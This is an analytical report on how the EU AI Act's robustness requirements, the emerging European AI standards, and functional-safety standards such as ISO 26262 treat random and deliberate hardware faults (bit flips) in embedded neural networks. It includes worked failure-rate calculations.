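Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to maintain an "appropriate level" of robustness throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 of *Article 15*, on the European Commission's site, requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise "within the system or the environment in which the system operates". Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, and they may use redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. *Recital 75* on artificialintelligenceact.eu is part of the Act's preamble, which explains the articles but creates no duties of its own. It gives the example of a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies.

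Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes paragraph 4, which concerns robustness to unintentional disturbances, from paragraph 5, which concerns cybersecurity against intentional ones. On this reading, paragraph 4 applies if a cosmic ray changes a model's bias parameter, and paragraph 5 applies if someone makes the same change with a laser.

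Paragraph 5 names several attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples, but not fault injection. The nearest entry, model poisoning, refers to components used in training, so it does not cover a bit flipped in a finished device. Nolte and colleagues propose that a vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when an ordinary program replaced the model. A memory chip vulnerable to Rowhammer remains vulnerable whatever it stores, so by this test the weakness is a general one. The extreme sensitivity of 32-bit biases would disappear with the network, so it is AI-specific. The general duty to resist attacks covers both. Under Recital 76, reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), providers should also consider the "underlying ICT infrastructure" as appropriate.

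A provider can meet the cybersecurity requirement by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The robustness and accuracy requirements still apply, according to *Recital 77* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A security certificate does not show that a system can withstand random bit flips.

The Act's article on risk management, *Article 9* on the European Commission's site, requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on sale to show that it complies with the Act's requirements, including Article 15. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but the Act lets them choose both.

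For random bit flips, a suitable metric could be the number of harmful errors per billion hours of operation. At the rate used earlier for the road-scene network, 20 flips per megabit per billion hours, a model that fills one megabyte of SRAM would have 160 flips in a billion hours. If a simulation showed that one flip in a hundred causes a harmful error, the model would have 1.6 harmful errors per billion hours, or about 1.4 a year across 100,000 devices running continuously. It would fail a threshold of one per billion hours but easily pass a threshold of ten. The provider must set the threshold before testing, but nothing in Article 9 prevents it from choosing ten.

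Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. *Annex IV*, on the European Commission's site, lists the contents, including the software and firmware versions, a description of the hardware on which the system is intended to run, the testing procedures and the metrics for robustness. An assessor can therefore see which chip the product uses and ask whether the tests accounted for it. Smaller companies may submit simplified documentation, which notified bodies must accept.

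### Self-assessment or a notified body

Article 43 determines who examines this evidence. For a product in Section A of Annex I, the maker follows the procedure in the product's own law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that procedure. Some product laws let a maker skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk model, the maker can do this only if it also applies harmonised standards, or technical specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

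Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body. The maker of a model that controls pressure in a gas network does its own assessment. If the maker takes "faults" to mean noisy sensor data and never tests the model with injected bit flips, no outside assessor will question that choice before the product is in use.

A notified body might not question it either. The 2026 amendment added a list of codes that define which AI systems a body may assess. The codes for machine learning distinguish systems by what they process, such as images and video or signals and audio, and none of them concerns the hardware, so a body's designation does not show whether its staff can judge a fault-injection test. Bodies that already work under Section A product laws may at first assess high-risk AI without a separate designation if they meet certain conditions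 on independence and competence. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028.

### Does "faults" include hardware faults?

The Act defines neither "fault" nor "robustness", and no court has had occasion to interpret Article 15(4), because the duty does not apply yet.

The wording of paragraph 4 supports including hardware faults. The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based", so a particle strike in the machine's memory happens "within the system". In the terminology of Avižienis and colleagues, the strike is a fault and the resulting wrong weight is an error, and paragraph 4 names both. Annex IV describes hardware as something on which the system runs, which could be read to mean that the chip is not part of the system. The chip would then belong to the environment in which the system operates, which paragraph 4 also covers.

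The reference to redundancy supports the same reading. Two identical copies of a network give the same wrong answer to a confusing image, so a second copy doesn't help with unusual inputs, but it does help when a hardware fault corrupts only one of them. Redundancy can also mean a different kind of backup, such as a radar beside a camera, which helps in both cases. Still, it would be odd to recommend redundancy in general and exclude the faults engineers most often use it for.

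Some of the literature supports this view. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets Article 15 as covering "component malfunctions" and includes controlled fault injection as an assessment method. It uses the term for chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately disrupt parts of a running service to see whether the rest keeps working. This is very different from flipping bits in a microcontroller's memory, though the principle is similar. Nolte and colleagues argue that every component should contribute to the robustness of the whole system, particularly where some components may fail. Their examples are sensors, databases and network connections rather than memory cells.

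However, Article 15(4) singles out faults that arise "in particular" from interaction with people or other systems. The legislators seem to have been thinking of misuse, odd inputs and incompatible software, though "in particular" does not limit the duty to such cases. Recital 75 attributes the undesirable behaviour to "limitations within the systems" or their environment, which describes a poorly trained model better than a well-trained one whose hardware is hit by a neutron.

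Writing on the Act tends to equate robustness with stability under changed inputs, as research on robustness does. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, define a robust system as one whose performance holds up under small perturbations of the input data, and they base their proposals for standards on that definition. Nolte and colleagues match the legal term to research on noisy data and on shifts between training and use. Neither paper discusses flipped weights or argues that hardware faults fall outside the Act. If the people who write standards and run assessments think of robustness the same way, they may leave out hardware faults without anyone having decided to exclude them.

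The 2026 amendment added an argument against including memory errors in Article 15 that neither paper could consider. Recital 37 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 describes the high-risk requirements as addressing "specific risks inherent to AI systems" and complementing the product laws in Annex I without duplicating them. Because memory errors affect all electronics, a manufacturer could argue that they fall under the product laws and that Article 15 covers only risks specific to AI.

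The argument is weaker than it looks. Recital 37 includes "poor robustness" among the risks inherent to AI, and a general test of the memory chip would not reveal features of the network, such as 32-bit biases, that make a bit flip dangerous. The recital also refers to products in Annex I, but a face-recognition camera may be high-risk only because of its use under Annex III, and not be subject to any demanding product law.

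On balance, Article 15(4) is best read as covering hardware faults. A maker who ignored them would be taking a legal risk, but so far a small one, because the Act specifies no fault rate, test method or minimum level of protection. Tamponi and colleagues criticise the robustness provisions in general for the same reason, saying they set objectives "without providing parameters, metrics, or acceptability thresholds".

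### What "as resilient as possible" can oblige

In the Commission's first draft of the Act, which *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes, high-risk systems "shall be resilient" to errors, faults or inconsistencies. Under a literal reading, any failure after a fault would have breached that rule. The final wording requires these systems to be as resilient as possible, so it allows for some failures.

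Taken literally, though, "possible" is also very demanding, because a maker could put three processors and a shielded memory into almost any product if cost, size and energy did not matter. Nolte and colleagues consider "as resilient as possible" the more specific form of the "appropriate level" in Article 15(1), and interpret it together with other articles. Article 8 refers to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 allows a residual risk if it is acceptable, and calls for a balance between the measures that serve different requirements.

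Read in this way, the phrase can require a maker to consider known faults, to adopt protection that is established and affordable for the product, and to justify any omission. It cannot require immunity to bit flips, and it cannot by itself impose a particular device such as a second processor or error-correcting memory. It also sets no figure that an authority could hold a maker to. The duty is strongest where protection needs few resources. In the speech-command network DS-CNN, the sensitive 32-bit tensors take up about 2.4 kilobytes, so two spare copies would need less than 5 kilobytes of flash, on chips that usually have at least 512 kilobytes. The maker of a high-risk product with such a network would struggle to argue that protecting the stored biases was impossible.

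The state of the art also changes. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must regularly reassess the appropriate level, since risk management under Article 9 is continuous. Authorities may eventually expect makers to know about findings such as those of Abumandour and colleagues on high-precision tensors.

The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidental faults but only "resilient" to attacks, from which Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for accidents is slightly stricter. They suggest that providers can mostly control the causes of accidental faults but cannot control attackers. This is only partly true for hardware, because a maker chooses the memory and its error correction but cannot control cosmic rays. Bit flips chosen by an attacker also do far more damage than random ones, so the evidence does not justify requiring less protection against attacks.

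### The new dates and what they leave open

Accounts of the 2026 reform give different adoption dates because the procedure had several steps. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council approved the text on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, which is the date it carries in the Official Journal. The Journal published it on 24 July, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

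| Date | Effect |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation and the changes to most Section B sector laws take effect |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements start for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements start for AI in Annex I products; AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |
| 2 August 2030 | Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

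The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* still gives the 2027 date. The reform postponed the duties by 16 and 12 months respectively. The August 2028 date changes little for cars and aircraft, because their robustness requirements still depend on future sector rules.

According to the regulation's preamble, the duties were delayed because the compliance standards, the guidance and the national supervisory authorities were late, and legislators feared that keeping the old dates would greatly increase costs. Nolte and colleagues report that the Commission had originally asked the standards organisations to finish by 30 April 2025. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again, and makers would then have to work out for themselves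 what Article 15 requires.

Until then, no authority can use Article 15 to demand evidence that an embedded model tolerates faults. Existing product laws continue to apply, so a medical device still needs its usual assessment. But for some uses in Annex III, such as face recognition at the entrance to a stadium, no product law requires comparable evidence.

Systems already on the market before the new dates need to comply only if their design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, this exemption covers all units of the same type and model. A company that sells the first unit of a camera in November 2027 can therefore go on selling identical cameras for years without meeting Article 15. The exception is cameras intended for public authorities, which are subject to the 2030 deadline. The regulation does not specify whether a different memory chip or a retrained network counts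 as a significant change, although either can alter how the product responds to a bit flip.

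## What the European AI standards cover and leave out

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the AI Act's requirement that systems be "as resilient as possible" into tests and criteria that makers can follow. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards organisations, are writing them in a joint committee, JTC 21. By early December 2026 they had completed one standard for the Act, on quality management, and circulated a draft on cybersecurity. The robustness standard, where random hardware faults would belong, was still only a registered project.

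### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects for standards, with robustness and cybersecurity as separate items. The robustness standard must "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(4) of the AI Act, which names faults alongside errors and inconsistencies. Where applicable, the standards must contain testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". A robustness standard that required testing only on noisy images would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

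Other passages allow the drafters to leave hardware out. The standards should focus primarily on hazards specific to AI and complement the product laws. They must also reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest experimental research. Fault injection is well established in smartcard evaluation, but the systematic evidence on high-precision tensors dates from 2026. Drafters could accept fault injection as a general method and still think it is too early to write requirements for particular tensors.

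Each harmonised standard must include an annex, known as Annex Z, that links its clauses to the Act and lists any relevant requirements it does not cover. The annex therefore determines the scope of the presumption of compliance. If the robustness standard explicitly excluded hardware faults, makers would have to show by other means that their products cope with them. But a maker could gain the presumption without testing for hardware faults such as bit flips if the annex listed Article 15(4) as fully covered and the standard contained only input tests.

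### Where the standards stand

The Commission's request set a deadline of 31 August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In October 2025 their technical board allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without the usual formal vote if the public enquiry on the draft was positive, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The board had already postponed new projects unrelated to the request.

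The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it sets requirements for the management systems of organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. The British standards body BSI, in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), links it to Article 17 of the Act, which concerns how a provider organises its work. Following EN 18286 therefore gives a provider no presumption that its product is robust under Article 15.

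The robustness text has moved from Part 2 to Part 5 of the planned prEN 18229 series. In May 2025, *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, described Part 2 as covering accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, listed three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, with transparency as Part 2. On 4 August, DIN registered Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness.

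According to DIN, the German draft of Part 2, dated January 2027, still has the old title "Accuracy and robustness", although its abstract describes a standard on transparency. A maker who orders it to learn about robustness will probably get the wrong document.

| Standard | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July, cited in the Official Journal in October |
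| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry draft dated May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German edition of the draft issued in August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Registered in August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Registered in August 2026, no draft listed |

Part 5 may well come too late for the request it is meant to fulfil, which expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the registration. For the cybersecurity standard, just going from enquiry draft to publication takes about eight months, with publication planned for 12 January 2027 according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The Commission can issue a new request, as it did in 2025 when the first one was outdated. The high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III begin in December 2027, so the drafters have little more than a year to write a standard, consult on it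 and leave makers time to run the tests.

### The cybersecurity draft

Under the draft standard prEN 18282, published as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a provider first describes the system's circumstances, including its assets and operating conditions. The provider then identifies vulnerabilities specific to AI, the threats that could exploit them and the resulting risks, and decides which risks are acceptable. After that, it chooses measures, tests them and documents each step. If a technique is not reasonably attainable for a system, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation.

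The measures fall under five classes of attack or weakness:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the data that the model learns from or, under the draft's wider definition, data used during operation;
- model poisoning, which the scope describes as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial attacks or model evasion, which the scope describes as inputs designed to make the model err;
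- confidentiality attacks, which extract training data, model parameters or other secrets;
- model flaws.

For each class, the draft has headings for preventing, detecting and responding to an attack, resolving its effects and limiting its impact. Another clause covers generative AI. The chapter on testing has headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and the exploitation of a model or algorithm, followed by combined tests and red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers. It also has headings for acceptance criteria and assumptions about what the attacker knows.

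No heading in the draft mentions hardware faults that corrupt stored parameters or computation. The draft concerns attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system, so it excludes random faults. It also leaves "conventional cybersecurity", which it defines as cybersecurity that is not AI-specific, to other standards. Under the test that Nolte and colleagues proposed, a fault attack on a model is partly AI-specific and partly conventional.

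### How a bit flip can fall between two standards

Suppose an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to flip a high bit in a 32-bit bias of a face-recognition camera's model, and the camera no longer recognises anyone on its list. The camera's maker has one team for the AI standard and another for general product security.

The AI team checks the attack against the five classes. The attacker has not touched the training data or any component used in training, so the first two do not apply. The camera's view of the scene is unchanged and nothing confidential has leaked, which rules out two more. "Model flaws" might fit if the team regards dependence on a single bias as a flaw, but a team that has never heard of sensitive biases has no reason to look for one. The team may conclude that the camera's memory is a matter for conventional security.

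The security team checks the firmware's signature, the update process and access to the debugging port. It treats the model as a file that nobody should replace, and a signature check at start-up would detect a changed file. But the check would miss a bit flip that occurs later in a working copy, or one that affects a weight only while the processor reads it, as in the laser experiments of Dumont and colleagues. Even a security team that tests for fault injection may concentrate on passwords and encryption keys, because it lacks the labelled images needed to measure how much recognition has deteriorated.

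The security team and the AI team could each complete their work correctly without anyone measuring how a flipped bit affects the camera. A single test that combines the security team's knowledge of plausible faults with the AI team's test data would close this gap. The maker can arrange this test without waiting for a standard, but someone has to be responsible for it.

The full text of prEN 18282 may narrow the gap. The public sample ends partway through the definitions, gives only the headings of the clauses on measures and tests, and omits Annex D, a binding list of AI-specific assets. The draft defines an attack as an attempt to "destroy, expose, alter, disable" or misuse an asset. If Annex D lists the parameters stored in a finished device, flipping their bits is an attack on a listed asset, and a provider could hardly leave it out of the analysis. The draft also defines model evasion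 more broadly than its scope suggests, to cover any attack that changes the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, which a chosen bit flip can do. A red team with the right equipment could test for such bit flips, but the headings don't indicate that it must.

ETSI, the third official European standards body, takes a broader approach to AI security in EN 304 223, which sets out thirteen principles for the whole life of an AI system, from design to disposal. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that the standard addresses vendors, integrators and operators and combines established security practice with measures for threats such as data poisoning. That combination is promising for fault attacks because the standard covers conventional security itself instead of leaving it to others. However, the Commission addressed its request to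 CEN and CENELEC and told them only to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate. A maker therefore cannot assume that following EN 304 223 satisfies Article 15(5).

### Why input tests do not measure fault resistance

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives background on existing methods, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a technical report in December 2023, according to Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023). Part 2, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has a certain property. Part 3, on statistical methods, became a draft international standard in December 2025.

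The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), defines robustness broadly as the ability of an AI system to maintain its performance "under any circumstances", which would include a particle strike. The methods are narrower. For instance, the draft defines stability as unchanged output "under specified perturbations on input". Its examples include power-line noise in heart recordings, lighting changes in images, unfamiliar accents in speech and gradual sensor degradation.

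In one of the methods, the tester sets a threshold in advance, measures performance on ordinary and disturbed data, and accepts the network if the drop stays below the threshold. If the permitted drop is two percentage points, a heart monitor passes if it correctly classifies 96 per cent of clean recordings and 95 per cent of noisy ones. The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as noise together with a worn sensor.

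The heart monitor's test changes only the input, so a network that passes it may still be vulnerable to hardware faults. If two devices ran the same network, one with 8-bit biases and the other with 32-bit, they would probably handle noise or fog about equally well, but only the second would contain the high-precision tensors that are sensitive to hardware faults.

The deployment clause in Part 3 comes closest to addressing hardware. Adapting a network to a particular chip can change its numerical precision or the order of its calculations, and the draft recommends checking that the adapted network still meets the earlier thresholds. This check would reveal a poor conversion to 8 bits, but not how the converted network behaves when a hardware fault occurs.

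The draft distinguishes deployed networks whose weights stay fixed from those that continue to learn. A network with a corrupted weight belongs to neither group. The draft requires providers to collect new data regularly and use it to recheck the network, which could expose a lasting error. But the check will miss a damaged weight in one customer's device if the provider runs it only on a reference copy.

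Part 5's writers could still reuse much of the draft. One of its methods measures the share of test cases in which the network fails and compares it with a preset threshold. If each test case were an injected fault, the same calculation would give a critical fault rate. Another method uses sampling techniques designed to find rare failures, which could also help testers find the harmful bit flips when most are harmless. Part 5 would have to add a fault model that specifies which bits can flip, how many flip at once and how long the errors last.

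### Guidance from Spain

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published advice for providers to use until the standards arrive. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025) came out of the country's regulatory sandbox, a pilot scheme in which companies and authorities tried out the Act's requirements together. The robustness guide, revised on 10 December 2025, is not binding, so a provider who follows it gains no presumption of compliance. It also names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing robustness, but that role has since passed to Part 5.

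The guide's discussion of faults begins with a strict reading of Recital 75, under which a system must be ready to interrupt its operation in a controlled manner if its provider cannot adequately guarantee robustness. This suits hardware faults well, since a device may be able to detect corrupt memory without being able to repair it. The guide has separate sections on resistance to errors and on redundancy and backup plans, where a maker would naturally look for advice on hardware.

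The guide defines robustness mainly through properties from the ISO/IEC draft, such as stability and sensitivity, and explains both in terms of changing inputs. In one of its examples, an AI-controlled insulin pump must keep its doses within the manufacturer's recommended limits when its inputs vary. A pump could pass that test and still calculate a dangerous dose after a bit flip. A separate circuit that enforced the limit would protect the patient in both cases, but a test that varies only the inputs cannot show whether the limit also works when the model's memory is corrupted.

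The guide's two running examples are a system that detects false reports and one that helps decide on staff promotions. To test the first, the guide proposes randomly changing 5 per cent of the words in each of an equal number of true and false reports and checking how the system responds. This test is sensible for office software, but a manufacturer of embedded devices has to work out the equivalent for a chip.

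### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues argue that "robust" means little until the provider has specified which aspect of performance has to remain stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances the system has to withstand ("robustness to what"). The relevant aspect of performance depends on how the system is used. A filter that selects videos for children should avoid letting harmful ones through, even if it blocks some harmless ones, while a shop may accept false alarms from a system that catches most thieves.

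One comparison covers two networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the first, which detects kidney cancer, against six kinds of adversarial attack. Another team trained the second, which detects signs of tuberculosis, on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both teams reported the same measure of accuracy before and after the attacks or the change of X-rays, but a good result in one test would be almost no evidence of a good result in the other.

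The questions "robustness of what?" and "robustness to what?" apply equally well to hardware faults, although Tamponi and colleagues answer the second only with changes to the input. They also cite an older definition of robustness as insensitivity to miscalculations of a model's parameters, which is close to fault resistance. For the face-recognition camera, a complete answer to both questions might be that the rate of missed faces rises by no more than one percentage point after any single bit flip in the stored parameters that lasts until the next restart. A tester can check that claim, and a buyer can see that it doesn't cover double flips or skipped instructions.

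Tamponi and colleagues propose standards in layers. General standards would define principles and terms. Standards for each domain would list the relevant disturbances, their causes and possible remedies, and link them to the stages of a system's life. Beneath these, the standards organisations would maintain a repository of recommended tests, benchmarks and practical experience, which providers could help to update. Tamponi and colleagues say that the use, the data and the type of model determine which disturbances matter. Their list omits the hardware, which also matters for an embedded model.

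A report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which Tamponi and colleagues cite, instead favours a small number of requirements for all sectors, with special rules only where strictly necessary. General standards are easier to write and maintain, and a company that sells both door cameras and heart monitors does not have to reconcile two sets of rules. JTC 21 has struggled to finish even the general texts, so a separate robustness standard for every domain might take many years. According to the same report, the general requirements should also be clear and prescriptive enough for specific uses, but Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible.

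Their criticism is convincing for changes of input, because fog on a road and a regional accent have little in common. Hardware faults vary less between sectors. A flipped bit in SRAM is physically the same event in a door camera and a heart monitor, so a general standard could list the main types of fault and specify how to report test results. Each sector would still have to estimate how often faults are likely to occur and decide how much harm is acceptable. A general Part 5 could therefore be more useful for hardware faults than for most other disturbances, if it covers them.

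### Who can see what the drafters decided

Outsiders have few ways of finding out whether Part 5 is meant to do so. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness on 27 November 2026. She had opened an inquiry in 2025 after Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that JTC 21 publishes neither the minutes of its meetings nor the interests its members represent, and that large technology companies dominate the work.

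The European Commission told the inquiry that standard-setting is a private, consensus-based activity in which its officials observe and advise but do not draft. It said it could not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard followed EU law and met the legal requirements. The Commission does decide whether to cite a finished standard in the Official Journal, and it plans to have its experts check each text against the Act and the standardisation request. When it checks Part 5, the Commission can ask how the standard, which must cover every element of Article 15(4), deals with a flipped bit. If the Commission then cites the standard, the European Parliament or a member state can still lodge a formal objection.

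## How safety rules for vehicles, aircraft, machines and medical devices treat random hardware faults

Functional safety, an engineering method that long predates AI standards, covers the hazards that arise when a product's electronics malfunction. Careful manufacturing cannot eliminate random hardware faults, because chips wear out and particles flip bits, so the method sets a tolerable rate of dangerous failures instead of requiring a product that never fails. The rate is lower when a failure could do more harm, and the maker must show that the design stays below it. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, describe the task as finding out how a device fails, quantifying how often, and detecting or mitigating whatever exceeds the tolerable rate.

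Only random faults count towards the rate. Mistakes in design or manufacture, such as specifying a car with square wheels (Texas Instruments, 2020), are "systematic" faults, which the standards exclude because a better development process can remove them. If a camera model misses pedestrians at night, the fault is systematic if nobody trained it on night scenes, but random if a neutron corrupted one of its biases.

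IEC 61508, the general standard for this method, dates from around 1998. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) explains that ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. ISO 26262 also sets out the arithmetic in detail.

### Integrity levels and targets for cars

A carmaker first lists the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and rates each by severity, exposure and controllability, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). Severity is how badly the event could injure people, exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and controllability is whether the driver or someone else could prevent the harm. Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the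 strictest. If the steering suddenly turned fully to one side at motorway speed, the event would be rated ASIL D because its severity and exposure are high and nobody could control it.

The required safety level depends on the hazard, whatever the technology. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions that India has adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), says the same of AI in general. A neural network that can trigger the brakes must therefore meet the same target as an ordinary program doing the same job.

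For hardware, ISO (2018) calls for two ratios and an assessment of random failures. The first ratio, the single-point fault metric (SPFM), covers faults that can cause a dangerous failure on their own. The second, the latent fault metric (LFM), covers faults that nobody notices until another fault occurs. A broken error-correction circuit is a typical latent fault, because it has no effect until a bit flips.

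SPFM = 1 − λ₁ / λ

LFM = 1 − λ₂ / (λ − λ₁)

Here λ is the total fault rate of the safety-related hardware, λ₁ is the rate of faults that lead directly to a dangerous failure because no mechanism catches them, and λ₂ is the rate of latent faults. A high SPFM can mean that protective mechanisms catch most faults, or that most faults are harmless anyway.

The third figure, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), is the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour over the system's operational life. Engineers state it in FIT, or failures per billion hours. Texas Instruments lists these targets:

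| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPFM, at least | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| LFM, at least | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| PMHF, at most | 100 FIT | 100 FIT | 10 FIT |

The standard only recommends the values for ASIL B and sets none for ASIL A. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year, 10 FIT corresponds to four dangerous failures a year.

Infineon points out that, instead of calculating the PMHF, the standard allows the maker to examine each possible cause of a dangerous failure separately, using failure rate classes. In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* mentions these classes.

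A chip can have a low failure rate and still miss the ratio targets, because too large a share of its faults are dangerous. Texas Instruments (2021) estimates that its automotive chip TCAN1167-Q1 has 19.31 faults of all kinds per billion hours, of which 19.08 are relevant to safety. Its PMHF is 3.67 FIT, well below the 10 FIT limit for ASIL D, but its SPFM is 80.75 per cent, which is too low even for ASIL B. The chip could still be part of an ASIL D system, because the targets apply to the complete function and other components can detect some of its failures.

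### Fault injection as evidence

A calculation of this kind starts with the fault rate of each component. Engineers can take the rate for permanent faults from reliability handbooks, but for soft errors they generally need the chip maker's radiation tests. Renesas distinguishes this raw rate, which describes the chip technology, from the PMHF, which describes the safety of the finished solution. To calculate the PMHF from the raw rate, engineers have to know which faults are dangerous and what fraction of those the protective mechanisms catch, known as the diagnostic coverage.

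Grosse, Hampton and colleagues write in *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms* that engineers begin with conservative estimates of coverage for each part of a chip and refine them with accurate fault analysis where necessary. One way to refine them is fault injection, in which engineers cause faults in a simulated or real circuit and count how many the safety mechanism detects. ISO 26262 recommends fault injection for testing safety mechanisms in hardware, most strongly at ASIL C and D. The mechanism's own logic needs testing too. Grosse and colleagues note that a fault there can cause the failure the mechanism is supposed to prevent.

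For an ordinary control program, a cautious engineer can often assume that every flipped bit is dangerous and rely on error correction. The maker of a large neural network stored in unprotected memory cannot assume this and has to claim that most flips are harmless. Whether they are depends on the model as well as the chip.

### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a network's weights fill 8 megabits of SRAM, and the memory has a soft error rate of 500 FIT per megabit. The expected number of flips is 8 × 500 = 4,000 per billion hours. If the network controlled an ASIL D function and every flip were dangerous, the memory's failure rate would be 400 times the 10 FIT budget.

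The rate of dangerous failures is the number of flips multiplied by the critical fault rate, the share of flips that are dangerous:

- at a critical fault rate of 0.1 per cent, 4,000 × 0.001 = 4 FIT, which is within the budget;
- at 1 per cent, 4,000 × 0.01 = 40 FIT, four times the budget.

Nobody can tell from a network's architecture or accuracy which of the two percentages applies, so the maker has to measure the rate on the model that will go into the car.

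Error-correcting memory is the other way to meet the budget. If it handles 99 per cent of bit flips, the rate falls from 40 FIT to 0.4 FIT, and the design passes with either critical fault rate. The 99 per cent figure also needs evidence, since simple codes can fail when one particle flips several bits at once.

A memory can meet the target for a ratio and still fail the target for the rate. At a critical fault rate of 1 per cent, 40 of the 4,000 flips are dangerous, so the memory's SPFM is 99 per cent, just enough for ASIL D, but its 40 FIT are far too many. The reverse is true of the Texas Instruments chip. A maker who reported only that 99 per cent of flips were harmless could make the memory appear to comply when it does not.

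Even 4 FIT may be too high for the weight memory, because the budget covers all the hardware that could cause the same dangerous event, including the sensor, the processor and the power supply. A designer might allow the weight memory only 1 FIT. However, the example uses a high soft error rate, 25 times the one assumed earlier for the road-scene network.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) measured such a share in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They flipped single weight bits in ResNet-50, an image classifier with 32-bit floating-point weights, and used only the sign bit and the eight exponent bits because they had seen no new misclassifications from flipping the other 23. On average, a flip caused the network to misclassify 1.8 per cent of the images it had previously classified correctly. A safety argument might use the average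 over all 32 bits, about 0.5 per cent, which would give 20 FIT in the example.

That conversion is probably too favourable, because a car's camera may process thousands of images before something restores a flipped weight. A flip that spoils one image in ten adds little to the average error rate across images, but on the road it would soon cause an error. The share of dangerous flips can therefore be much larger than the share of wrong images. However, many wrong labels do no harm. Geissler and colleagues account for this by multiplying the probability of each type of loss by its severity. In a traffic-camera example, they separated harmless confusions between vehicle classes from serious ones.

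### What the AI documents for cars add

ISO 26262 applies when a camera model misses a pedestrian because something has broken. The model can also miss the pedestrian because the sun is low, even when all the hardware works as designed. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers such insufficiencies.

In December 2024, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extended both standards to AI. Its scope includes "random hardware errors of AI elements", and its examples of AI elements include the trained model. It therefore clearly covers a bit flip in the weights of a car's AI model, while the wording of the AI Act's robustness article is less clear about such faults.

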